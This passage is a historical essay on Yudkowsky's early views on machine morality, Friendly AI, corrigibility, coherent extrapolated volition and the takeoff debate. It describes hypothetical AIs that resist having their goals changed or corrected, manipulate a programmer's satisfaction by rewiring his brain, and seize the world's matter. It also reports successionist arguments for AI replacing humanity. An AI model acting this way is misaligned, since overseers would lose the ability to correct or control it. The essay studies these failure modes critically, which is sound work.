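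In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, while about a quarter leaned the other way. Yudkowsky's first premise was therefore respectable, though his reasons for holding it were not especially good. He recalled in 2008 that right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, much as red things look red, and that he had assumed no human could explain it.

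When pressed for a definition in January 1999, he wrote in *Re: Subjective Morality* that objective morality was "the set of choices made by an SI", a superintelligence. This makes the claim that a superintelligence would be good true by definition and therefore useless. Even a superintelligence that ground up the Earth for raw materials would be acting morally under this definition.

He also predicted that all superintelligences would make the same choice, or would at least agree that some choices were wrong. Such agreement would be weaker evidence than he thought. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro later pointed out that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to improve its hardware and software, gather resources and stay in operation. Superintelligences might therefore agree on a great deal because the same things are useful to all of them, without having discovered any moral truth.

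### Whether a greater intelligence would find them

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky defended this premise by appealing to the past. He argued that a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and that people in every earlier period got things wrong because they lacked arguments discovered later. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be discovered as he had already found. He also thought that anyone who uses an argument accepts that better thinking leads to better conclusions.

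That is a good reason for modesty about present moral opinions, and if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably be better placed than any human to find them. But it would have to look for them and recognise them. Physicists can test theories by experiment, but people test moral theories largely against their feelings about particular cases, and a machine would have nothing similar unless someone gave it to the machine. Whoever programs a search for moral truth must also specify what counts as finding it, and that choice reintroduces the builder's values.

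### Whether finding them would be enough

In February 1997, John K. Clark, another subscriber, objected to the last premise, arguing that reason imposes choices on people just as evolution does. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: The Meaning of Life* that the issue was what a person identifies with: "If I identify with reason and act in accordance with reason, I am free." This may describe how Yudkowsky, then a teenager, experienced his own decisions, but it doesn't explain why a machine would identify with reason in that sense.

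The hard case for this belief is a very capable mind with a trivial goal. Bostrom's well-known 2003 example is a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. It understands physics, economics and people better than anyone alive. Suppose also that moral truths exist, and that it has read all of moral philosophy and correctly concluded that paperclips are worthless and killing people is wrong.

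What it does next depends on how it chooses. If N is the number of paperclips, it picks the action with the highest expected N. Call the moral discovery M. Learning M tells it nothing about how many paperclips a factory will produce, so for every action

E(N | action, M) = E(N | action)

and its choice stays the same. Its knowledge of ethics is still useful, for example in predicting which plans will make people angry and how to reassure them.

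A superintelligence designed to make as many paperclips as possible would not rewrite itself to care about morality, although it could. It would judge that change, like every other option, by how many paperclips it expected to result, and a machine that cared about people would make fewer.

Bostrom later called the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at working out how to achieve ends. He allowed for some weak exceptions, since a very stupid system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom used the thesis against people who say that a more intelligent AI would be more moral than humans, who would then have no right to object to what it did. They replied that a search for the best plan can serve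 any goal.

One reply from some moral realists is that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. On this view, the paperclip machine has not grasped that killing is wrong and can only predict what people will call wrong. Philosophers in the 2020 survey were fairly evenly divided on whether moral judgements motivate in this way. Bostrom answers that the dispute makes little practical difference. Even if full moral understanding necessarily motivates, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever else such understanding requires, and it would be just as dangerous.

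The other reply, made by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), is that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine able to outwit humanity in every field needs general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's own aims, while the machine in the orthogonality thesis needs only skill in choosing means. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Levels of Intelligence* made a similar point, that a paperclip maximiser can remain one only if it never questions its purpose. Another asked by what standard the maximiser would decide that some other purpose was better.

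That question is difficult for the realist. People usually give up an ambition because it conflicts with something else they care about. The paperclip machine cares only about paperclips, so however thoroughly it questions its aim, it will judge that aim by how many paperclips result.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that a brilliant mind with an absurd goal is possible. That is enough to refute the idea that goodness comes automatically with intelligence, because that idea allows no exceptions. The thesis doesn't establish how often any particular way of building AI would produce such a mind, and some methods might tend to produce decent machines.

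### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008, in which he referred to his earlier selves as if they were other people, such as "Eliezer1997". By his account, the trouble started in 2000 with the zero in the calculation. He had reasoned that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it isn't right to respect people's wishes either, and that case can be ignored. But people would still mind dying. If a superintelligence found no objective purpose and acted on some arbitrary one, the loss would be enormous by the standards of everyone it killed. Putting a loss of L in place of the zero gives

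p × V(a) − (1 − p) × L

and the value of p now matters a great deal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not immediately abandon the argument that a superior intelligence would be good by itself. He treated human-friendly goals as insurance in case there was no objective morality. The Singularity Institute originally meant to build an AI as soon as possible. Within about eight months of its founding, he had begun to worry that intelligence might not bring benevolence, and he turned to the design programme he called Friendly AI.

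His writings from those years show that he moved away from this belief slowly. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still rated this "probably true", but marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. In January 2002, in *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, he called his FAQ "a bit obsolete" but recommended it as a starting point. In another message that month, he left open whether the meaning of life had a real answer, arguing that nobody could rule one out without understanding how evolution had produced creatures who look for it. In June, in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, he asked whether the appreciation of life, truth and joy was universal or whether individuals could legitimately disagree about it. He thought they could if there was no objective morality,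 and added that his design could handle either case.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his break with this belief to late 2002. He had begun to think of intelligence as optimisation, a process that can steer the world towards any outcome. When he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, he saw what they would have done if anyone had built them. Until then he had believed that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but that the Singularity could not go wrong, because it would be too intelligent "to be corrupted or lost". Now he realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me." He decided that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. This was a damaging admission in a field that gave credit to people who had working programs, or who at least said they were ready to start writing them if funded.

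The only source for the story of a single moment is his own account, written six years after the event, and he told his readers that memories fade and that people rebuild them each time they recall them. The messages from 2001 and 2002 do confirm his slow retreat before that moment.

In *Singularitarian FAQ*, written after Friendly AI had joined the programme, Gordon Worley rated the chance of a disaster as high for the moment. He mentioned an AI that is told to love its creator and fills the universe with copies of him, but thought any serious project would avoid such blunders "with ease". He worried more about an evil AI that took all matter for its own use. His last resort, for 2040 or earlier, was to run through every possible program, perhaps with a genetic algorithm, until a Friendly AI turned up. This plan works only if somebody already has a test for Friendliness. In *The Magnitude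 of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled having to talk another would-be AI builder out of much the same idea.

Yudkowsky later disowned the whole period, describing anything he had written before about 2003 as "me as a kid" in a remark reproduced in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*. A few readers still prefer his early views, and one replied there that he had since let emotion guide his logic.

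### Machines as rightful heirs

The three premises could all be true and humanity might still die out. A superintelligence that found the objectively best goals and pursued them would be good, but those goals might not include keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2000, writing that if superintelligences broke people up for their atoms, they might be right to do so, and that people intelligent enough to understand the reasons would agree. He called the extreme case the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He much preferred a future in which everybody lived, but he thought that even if everyone knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating something better would be a less pointless way to die than old age or a nanotechnological war.

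The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described a gentler version of this outcome in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture was outgrowing biology. Parents once passed on almost everything through their genes, but people now keep most of what they know in language, books and machines. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, he thought, culture would no longer need human bodies. Moravec saw these machines as humanity's children, who would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us and would have good reason to do so.

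The comparison with children makes the prospect sound natural, but it assumes a good deal. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to replace everyone else's children. Children also inherit much of their parents' emotional make-up, so parents can expect them to care about some of the same things, whereas a machine would do so only if its makers designed it that way.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, leaned towards building superior intelligences without assuming that they would be kind to people. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, trillions of times more capable than people. He called those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans, and expected a war between them to kill billions. He took seriously the possibility that artilects would treat humans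 as humans treat insects, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists because he regarded the creation of godlike minds as a goal of cosmic importance.

By 2025, writers on AI were calling people with such views "successionists". The best known is Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued in four steps that AI or AI-enhanced humans would inevitably succeed present people:

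1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and decides how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps hold, they support only a forecast, not Sutton's approval of the result. He said that people could choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear, but that should depend on what the machines are like. The paperclip maximiser would also be more intelligent than people and gain power, yet hardly anyone would be proud of it.

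Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, tries to meet this difficulty with his idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025. He thinks a successor should at least be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new forms of value. This position is more defensible than trusting whatever AI comes, but it brings back the problem of building an AI with the right qualities and adds the problem of telling whether a machine is conscious. People who want a worthy successor therefore have as much reason as anyone else to fear carelessly built AI.

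Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that the idea appeals to people who build or admire AI because they want to think they are doing good but suspect that AI may displace humanity. If the displacement is itself good, the conflict disappears. This may well explain why successionism spreads, but it is not evidence that the view is false.

### Posthumans who are still us

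Most transhumanists, however, wanted to become posthuman themselves, or at least to see people they loved do so. Someone who pays to be frozen hopes to wake up, and gains nothing from a splendid machine civilisation that doesn't care to revive him. Yudkowsky had the same wish even at his most impersonal. Defending the Singularity in 2000, he mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to live to see it.

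Their answer to the successionists relies on continuity. A child grows into an adult with abilities the child could not have imagined, but nobody says the adult has replaced the child, because memories, attachments and plans carry over from year to year. A person who gradually gained a better memory, a longer life and eventually a mind far beyond the human range could be the same person in the same sense. Moravec himself supplied a theory for this, that a person is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter. He described a robot surgeon that would transfer a patient's mind to a computer layer by layer while the patient stayed awake. For transhumanists who accept that theory, even merging with machines can count as survival.

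A successionist can reply that continuity is a matter of degree. After a million years of improvement, a posthuman might have less in common with the person it started as than a new AI, trained on human books and conversation, has with people today. If so, it is unclear why the chain of small steps should matter so much.

The difference between gradual change and replacement matters mainly to the people alive at the start. Gradual change need not kill anyone, and it lets each person refuse or postpone the next step, a choice that replacement does not offer. They may also have more confidence in a future that grows out of their own attachments than in one that depends on a machine being conscious, which nobody yet knows how to verify.

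## Friendly AI as a design goal

Once Yudkowsky stopped expecting goodness to come with intelligence, he had to work out how to build it in. He called the resulting programme Friendly AI, with a capital F because he meant something more exact than a pleasant manner. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

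The definition concerns what a machine does, so a Friendly AI need not feel anything like friendship. It also covers machines far more intelligent than humans, so Yudkowsky ruled out any method that works only while the AI is stupid or believes something false.

He assumed a simple working model of the content of Friendliness, based on what people want for themselves. The AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that the person affected has not chosen. It should also try to prevent these things and to fulfil people's requests. But he thought arguments about content were mostly a distraction. A Friendly AI must also be able to learn what Friendliness is and have the goal of learning it. Any AI clever enough to be dangerous would be good at learning, so he put most of his effort into giving it that goal.

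### Obedience, laws and present machines

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI fulfils requests because it expects this to be Friendly, whereas an obedient machine carries out its instructions even when they are harmful or badly worded. The AI's confidence is perhaps 98 per cent, which leaves room for exceptions, such as a request from Saddam Hussein. The AI may also think a programmer's correction is wrong and accept it only because it is young and unsure of itself. Yudkowsky regarded this as ordinary thinking and told programmers not to treat it as rebellion.

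Many people's first idea for a safe machine comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which three built-in laws forbid robots to harm people, make them obey, and let them protect themselves only where the other laws permit it. Yudkowsky objected that if a rule imposed from outside conflicts with an AI's goals, every improvement in the AI's thinking helps it find a way around the rule. The programmers must then add a second rule to protect the first and a third to protect the second, until they come to fear any increase in the machine's understanding. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

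Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, added an objection that would apply even if the rules held. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of 245 parts:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅

Programmers who give the AI ten commandments have at best copied rough versions of the first ten parts, and the AI gives no weight to the other 235. If the list includes safety but not liberty, the AI will lock everybody up to gain a tiny amount of safety. He conceded that human psychology is not really a sum of this kind, but the point does not depend on the exact formula.

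Friendly AI is also a separate subject from the ethics of present machines. A bank's program that unfairly rejects loan applications does harm, but people can complain and the bank can replace the program. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argued that superintelligence raises quite different problems, because it might be able to stop anyone from interfering with it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, later discussed the two subjects in separate sections, one on the near future of AI and others on machines that approach or exceed human intelligence.

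Yudkowsky planned for the most powerful AI he could imagine, as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest lorries. He assumed that the AI would improve itself to superintelligence within hours or weeks, have its own nanotechnology, and not need human cooperation. He thought this was the most likely outcome, but his case for preparing for it did not depend on that. An AI that runs a city's traffic can endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence can endanger billions, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of superintelligence deserves as much attention as the certainty of a traffic-control AI.

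### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky's design starts by distinguishing supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals. The AI values a subgoal only as a way of reaching another goal, as a commuter values getting into the car. Yudkowsky called a goal's value in the AI's calculations its "desirability", and a subgoal gets all its desirability from what the AI expects it to lead to.

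He gave an example with numbers. An AI rates an action at 23.75 and leaving it undone at 8.94, so taking the action gains 14.81. Some earlier event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to the action. The desirability of that event is

0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

If the AI learns that the action will achieve less than expected, and the gain drops to 10.06, the desirability of the event falls to 8.35 without anyone having to lower it.

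In what Yudkowsky called a cleanly Friendly system, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Other goals are desirable only if they lead to Friendliness, so it doesn't have to overrule them. For example, the AI will try to improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more.

Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a supergoal with a high value. This would be the easy way to get a young AI to concentrate on improving itself instead of helping the people nearby, but the AI would then go on improving itself even where this hurt people. He proposed that programmers instead work out why they wanted the AI to improve itself and give it that reason, so that it would stop if the reason no longer applied.

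### The programmers' statements as evidence

An AI can correct mistaken beliefs about how to achieve its goals by testing them. An AI that believes setting a sponge on fire will make the sponge wet needs to try it only once to learn otherwise. But an AI cannot learn from this kind of experiment that its supergoal is wrong, and an AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

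Yudkowsky described how an AI with three supergoals would reason if its programmers wanted to delete one. Its future self will pursue only two goals if it lets them and all three if it stops them. The AI judges both futures by the goals it has now, so it stops them. It doesn't need malice or a desire to survive for its own sake to do this.

Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals. He distinguished Friendliness itself from the AI's current description of it. An AI that aims to satisfy whatever its description of Friendliness contains could succeed by rewriting the description to make it easy to satisfy. An AI that aims at one fixed description will not do that, but it will also resist the programmers' attempts to improve the description. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at Friendliness itself and to treat every description, including the one it started with, as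 a guess. He called this external reference semantics.

What the programmers type is then evidence about Friendliness. Yudkowsky worked through a case with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The AI is 90 per cent sure that some action is Friendly, and a programmer tells it that the action is unFriendly. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds that fit what the AI knows. In 10,000 of them the action is unFriendly, and in 9,000 of those the programmer notices and objects. In the other 90,000 the action is Friendly, and the programmer objects by mistake in only 9. After hearing the objection, the AI calculates the probability that the action is unFriendly as

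9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%

In Yudkowsky's example, one sentence from a programmer reverses the AI's fairly confident opinion that an action is Friendly. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers, and the result depends almost entirely on the AI's belief that programmers wrongly object to a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times. If the AI thought they did so once in ten times, there would be 9,000 mistaken objections and 9,000 correct ones, and the same sentence would leave it 50 per cent confident that the action was Friendly.

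Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask questions. If it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the Friendly action by guessing, and a 90 per cent chance if it asks the programmers first, it should ask. On this view, it should also avoid anything that would prevent it from asking later, because shutting out its programmers would reduce its chances of being Friendly.

At first, the AI's trust in the programmers comes from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers were reliable, since the AI could check their record. If they claimed 99 per cent confidence and were right 95 per cent of the time, the AI would learn to read "99" as "95". If it caught them in a deliberate lie, it would have reason to doubt everything else they had told it, so he forbade them to lie to it or exaggerate.

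A harder problem is that the AI's reason for accepting correction lasts only while the programmers know something it doesn't. An AI that believes it understands Friendliness better than they do will still listen, but it has no more reason to defer to them than a doctor has to accept a patient's diagnosis. Yudkowsky wanted this because he hoped the mature AI would be wiser than its makers. But an AI that has misunderstood what "Friendliness" refers to may become just as confident and resist correction when it most needs it.

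### A badly stated goal

Yudkowsky illustrated the design with four imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first conversation, the AI has a fixed supergoal. The programmer protests that making copies of him isn't what he meant by love. The AI agrees, but sees that changing its goal would lead to fewer copies, so it carries on making them.

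The programmer then tries a patch. In the second conversation, the AI has a higher goal of making him satisfied with its goal system. It drops the copies at once, but it has noticed that it could make him far more satisfied by rewiring his brain. When he objects that his satisfaction matters only because of the things he is satisfied with, the AI replies that he will soon be satisfied with this too.

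The AI in the third conversation treats the instruction as evidence of what a sane version of the programmer would want. It accepts the correction immediately because a later statement probably reflects better information, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

In the last conversation the AI still thinks that it should probably make the copies. But it remembers having misunderstood goals before, and it compares the cost of waiting with the cost of being wrong. Let q be the chance that it has misunderstood, L the loss if it acts on a misunderstanding, and c the cost of asking. It should ask whenever

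q × L > c

Asking the programmer would delay the AI by about ten seconds, while a misunderstanding would destroy the Midwest, so asking is worthwhile even if the chance of a misunderstanding is tiny. The AI asks, and the programmer is horrified. The AI then makes a note to check more often and asks him what he meant.

The example shows why willingness to be corrected is not enough without caution. To decide that it should ask, the AI must already know that destroying the Midwest by mistake would be very bad, though the programmer never says so. An AI that put the loss at zero would have no reason to wait. Yudkowsky meant the AI to learn such things through long training and practice with imagined failures, so by the time it asks the right question, it already knows a good deal about human values.

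### Keeping it Friendly through self-modification

A seed AI, which starts below human level and rewrites itself, might replace all its original code. Anything the programmers wanted to keep would have to survive thousands of changes they hadn't made and perhaps couldn't understand.

Yudkowsky compared Friendliness to a fast method of sorting data. If someone replaces the AI's fast sorting program with a slower one, the AI will switch it back. If someone deletes the fast program and every memory of it, the AI will eventually reinvent it, because it needs to sort things quickly. He wanted every part of the goal system to be something the AI would have invented itself if the programmers had not thought of it first. Any other feature would eventually disappear. Even the source code would have no special authority, since the AI would treat each line as a record of what some programmer once thought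 was a good idea.

A Friendly AI asked to judge a new AI of roughly the same design would probably call it untested and recommend precautions. It should then reach the same verdict about itself, unless it is biased in its own favour. Yudkowsky argued that such a bias is a product of human evolution that nobody need build into a machine. An AI without that bias would therefore agree to be watched and would not hide its thoughts from the programmers.

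The comparison with sorting is convincing for everything except Friendliness itself. An AI that loses a fast sorting program will rewrite it because it still has the goal the program served. If someone deletes its goal of being Friendly, it has no remaining reason to restore that goal. Yudkowsky recognized this. He wrote that an AI could recover Friendliness from nothing only if there were an objective morality that could be proved to a mind that cares about nothing, and he no longer counted on that. He hoped that an AI that lost its Friendliness entirely would shut itself down, provided its programmers had prepared it to do so. Otherwise, he relied on the whole system to judge and repair its parts, as people use most of their principles to reconsider one of them.

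He also wanted the design to produce the same Friendly AI no matter which competent team built it. To achieve this, the AI would keep only those of its programmers' principles that rested on what nearly all humans share. He imagined combining everyone's preferences. Selfish preferences would largely cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce one another. But other widely shared attitudes would also add up. If most people care little about the suffering of farm animals, for example, this procedure would not cancel their indifference.

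### The reception in 2001

The work began as a short supplement to Yudkowsky's paper on building an AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians on 18 April that after eight months it had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper, which was 360. He was circulating this version for comment and asked people to check the list of frequently asked questions, which he promised would answer theirs, before commenting.

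Wired News covered the draft that month in "Making HAL Your Pal", an article by Declan McCullagh whose title refers to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such coverage was unusual for a long technical document by a 21-year-old with no degree, from an institute less than a year old.

Version 1.0 followed on 15 June with two endorsements at the front. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", though he later rejected much of the programme. Eric Drexler, the leading figure in nanotechnology, wrote that the institute had begun to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. The institute chose these quotations, so they are poor evidence of what most readers thought, but they do show that both men took the subject seriously.

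The document is hard to read. Yudkowsky invented terms such as "shaper/anchor semantics" and "causal validity semantics", used the pronoun "ve" for the AI, and explained some of his central ideas through stories and imaginary dialogues. Most of the mathematics is simple arithmetic with made-up numbers, and there is no runnable program. He described his main conclusion about philosophical self-correction as very tentative. He expected to be able to rely on it more after a year or two, when people would be building Friendly AI systems for research, but nobody built one to this design.

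### Bostrom's advice on the first goal

Bostrom brought the problem to academic readers in 2003 with a six-page paper in plain English, which introduced the paperclip maker. In his scenario, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It also resists "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal.

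He also described less absurd failures. The builders might make a superintelligence that served only themselves or their funders. Or the superintelligence might create a world that people today would think they wanted, but that had permanently lost something essential to a good human life.

Bostrom advised making friendliness the superintelligence's top goal, and he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He cared less about the size of the share, because if the machine could do as much as he expected, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life.

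Bostrom also argued that a friendly machine would stay friendly. Someone who wants to become a person who will hurt you is not your friend, and a machine likewise judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. The argument may not apply to humans, who have competing desires and may not have a top goal at all. Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence one explicit goal so that the argument would apply to it.

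This advice is risky unless the builders are sure they have chosen the right goal. A machine with an explicit and permanent goal would defend it for the same reason whether the goal was friendliness or making paperclips. This is why Yudkowsky had designed his AI to be uncertain about its supergoal. Bostrom suggested reducing the danger by leaving the details of the goal to the machine. Its makers could ask it to estimate how they would judge each outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. This would help only if the machine already wanted to answer honestly and act on its answer.

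### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The following year Yudkowsky proposed something similar as the aim of the whole programme. *Creating Friendly AI* had told the AI to look for Friendliness without defining it very precisely. Yudkowsky now suggested that the AI should look for what humanity would want under better conditions, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

"Volition" here means the desire behind a particular choice. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is box B even though his decision is box A. Anyone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without giving him what he wanted.

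"Extrapolated" means that the AI works out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would model each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. The AI finds that Fred's motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, Fred would be appalled by his plan, so his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

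The AI would count the volitions of all humans alive when it starts, about six billion in 2004. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to have no more say than anyone else. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wished not to ruin the future. He couldn't tell them to adopt his values, since they would give him the same advice about theirs. He could tell them to distrust their present opinions and include everyone, so he thought he should do the same. Including everyone would also give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. The AI would not count chimpanzees at the start, but the extrapolated humans could decide to include them.

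"Coherent" refers to how the AI would combine the results. In the original version, it would consider the strength and clarity of people's wishes rather than take a majority vote, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making something happen. The AI should also be wary of wishes that present people couldn't understand. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to us, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying any. Where people's wishes did not converge, it should leave the choice open. If it could make no sense of humanity's wishes, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

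#### Why it was obsolete in two days

Yudkowsky wrote in the introduction to "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) that the essay should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days. He withdrew something much narrower than CEV itself, although people sometimes repeat the remark as if he had given up the whole idea.

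Eliezer Yudkowsky had confused two possible roles for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It could be the system under which people live after the Singularity, or a starting procedure for determining what system humanity wants, which that system would then replace. He decided that he meant the second. Rules about how much agreement each kind of action needs suit a permanent system, but in a starting procedure they could do harm, because people would need an unrealistic degree of agreement to replace them. "Compromise is itself a meta-rule," he wrote, and it is hard to remove if removing it requires a compromise. He kept the extrapolation and made the rules optional. He warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

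#### What could go wrong

The change made an existing danger worse, because a large enough majority that can rewrite the procedure can also rewrite it to exclude everyone else. Yudkowsky discussed a case in which 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to disenfranchise the kinder 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance, arguing that programmers who guarantee the results they like have taken over the world.

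A libertarian reader worried that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that he would not write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also would not have the AI follow each person's volition separately, because a collective procedure could choose to give all individuals complete control of their own lives, but a system of separate individuals could never vote to become anything else. Infants were another difficulty, since their own minds may contain no wish to become adult humans.

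Eliezer Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure this was a good idea, because an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage and vetoed the whole future.

CEV handles the question of moral truth better than Yudkowsky's teenage theory did. If there is an argument about morality that every open-minded person would accept, the extrapolated versions of people will find it and the AI will act on it. If there isn't, the AI still has human wishes to work from. But the programmers have to define "knew more" and "thought faster" before anyone's extrapolated volition can correct those definitions, and different definitions might lead to different futures. Yudkowsky accepted this as unavoidable and hoped that any reasonable starting point would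 lead to a pleasant future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that people would enjoy arguing about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead of working on it, so he introduced charges on the SL4 mailing list. Anyone who wanted to speculate there about what humanity's volition would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### What became of the programme

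By 2004 Yudkowsky thought his 2001 theory was "not even close" to right, though he could see the beginnings of CEV in it. He also thought that choosing a good aim was easier than making an AI pursue any chosen aim without wiping out humanity. A theory of the right aim is no help until someone can make an AI pursue it. Someone who trained an AI to make people smile, for example, might get a solar system covered in tiny smiley faces.

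This problem remained after the term "Friendly AI" fell out of use. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues published a paper on "corrigibility", meaning that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. They examined several ways of designing such an AI and found none satisfactory. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky rejected CEV as the aim of a first attempt at advanced AI, arguing that it was too complicated to get right the first time.

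Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is now used mostly as an argument. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an Alignment Forum encyclopaedia entry last updated by the site's users in February 2025, presents it as a reason that programming an AI with our own account of our desires would not be enough.

The institute has moved away from trying to build a Friendly AI. In early 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, by then its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their case rests partly on a change in how developers make AI. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that programmers would write the goal system themselves and could see what was in it. Developers now train large neural networks on data, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue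 that nobody can choose what a superintelligence trained this way will want.

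## Objections to Friendly AI from other transhumanists

Yudkowsky wanted more than a few people working on Friendly AI. He thought it should come before every other project, because the success of the others depended on it. His case, which he spread over many documents, comes to this:

1. Once an AI can improve its own design, a hard takeoff is likely.
2. The first superintelligence could control everything that happens afterwards.
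3. Most of the goals it might have would be disastrous for people.
4. Somebody must therefore learn how to make an AI benevolent before anybody builds one that can improve itself.

Yudkowsky's case for Friendly AI depended heavily on a hard takeoff. In a 2003 message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that he worried about "FOOMgoing AIs", meaning AIs that improve themselves explosively. If powerful organisations merely owned influential programs that could not do this, he wrote, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics". A transhumanist who doubted the hard takeoff could therefore reject his priorities without disputing his claims about goals.

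The claim about goals, that AIs are not "automatically nice", met less resistance. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is not a transhumanist, readily agreed with it when Yudkowsky challenged him to say which steps of the argument he denied. But the conclusion also depends on people being able to solve the problem before they have an advanced AI to study, which is not among the listed steps. Ben Goertzel thought they couldn't, while Bill Hibbard thought the technical problem was much easier than Yudkowsky did.

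### One project against the world economy

Robin Hanson attacked the idea that a single project could take over the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, in June 2008 and at much greater length that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson is known as the chief critic of the case for Friendly AI, but he accepted parts of it. He agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. He also expected explosive growth. In his view, growth had already jumped to a faster rate with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, the next jump would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every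 week to every month.

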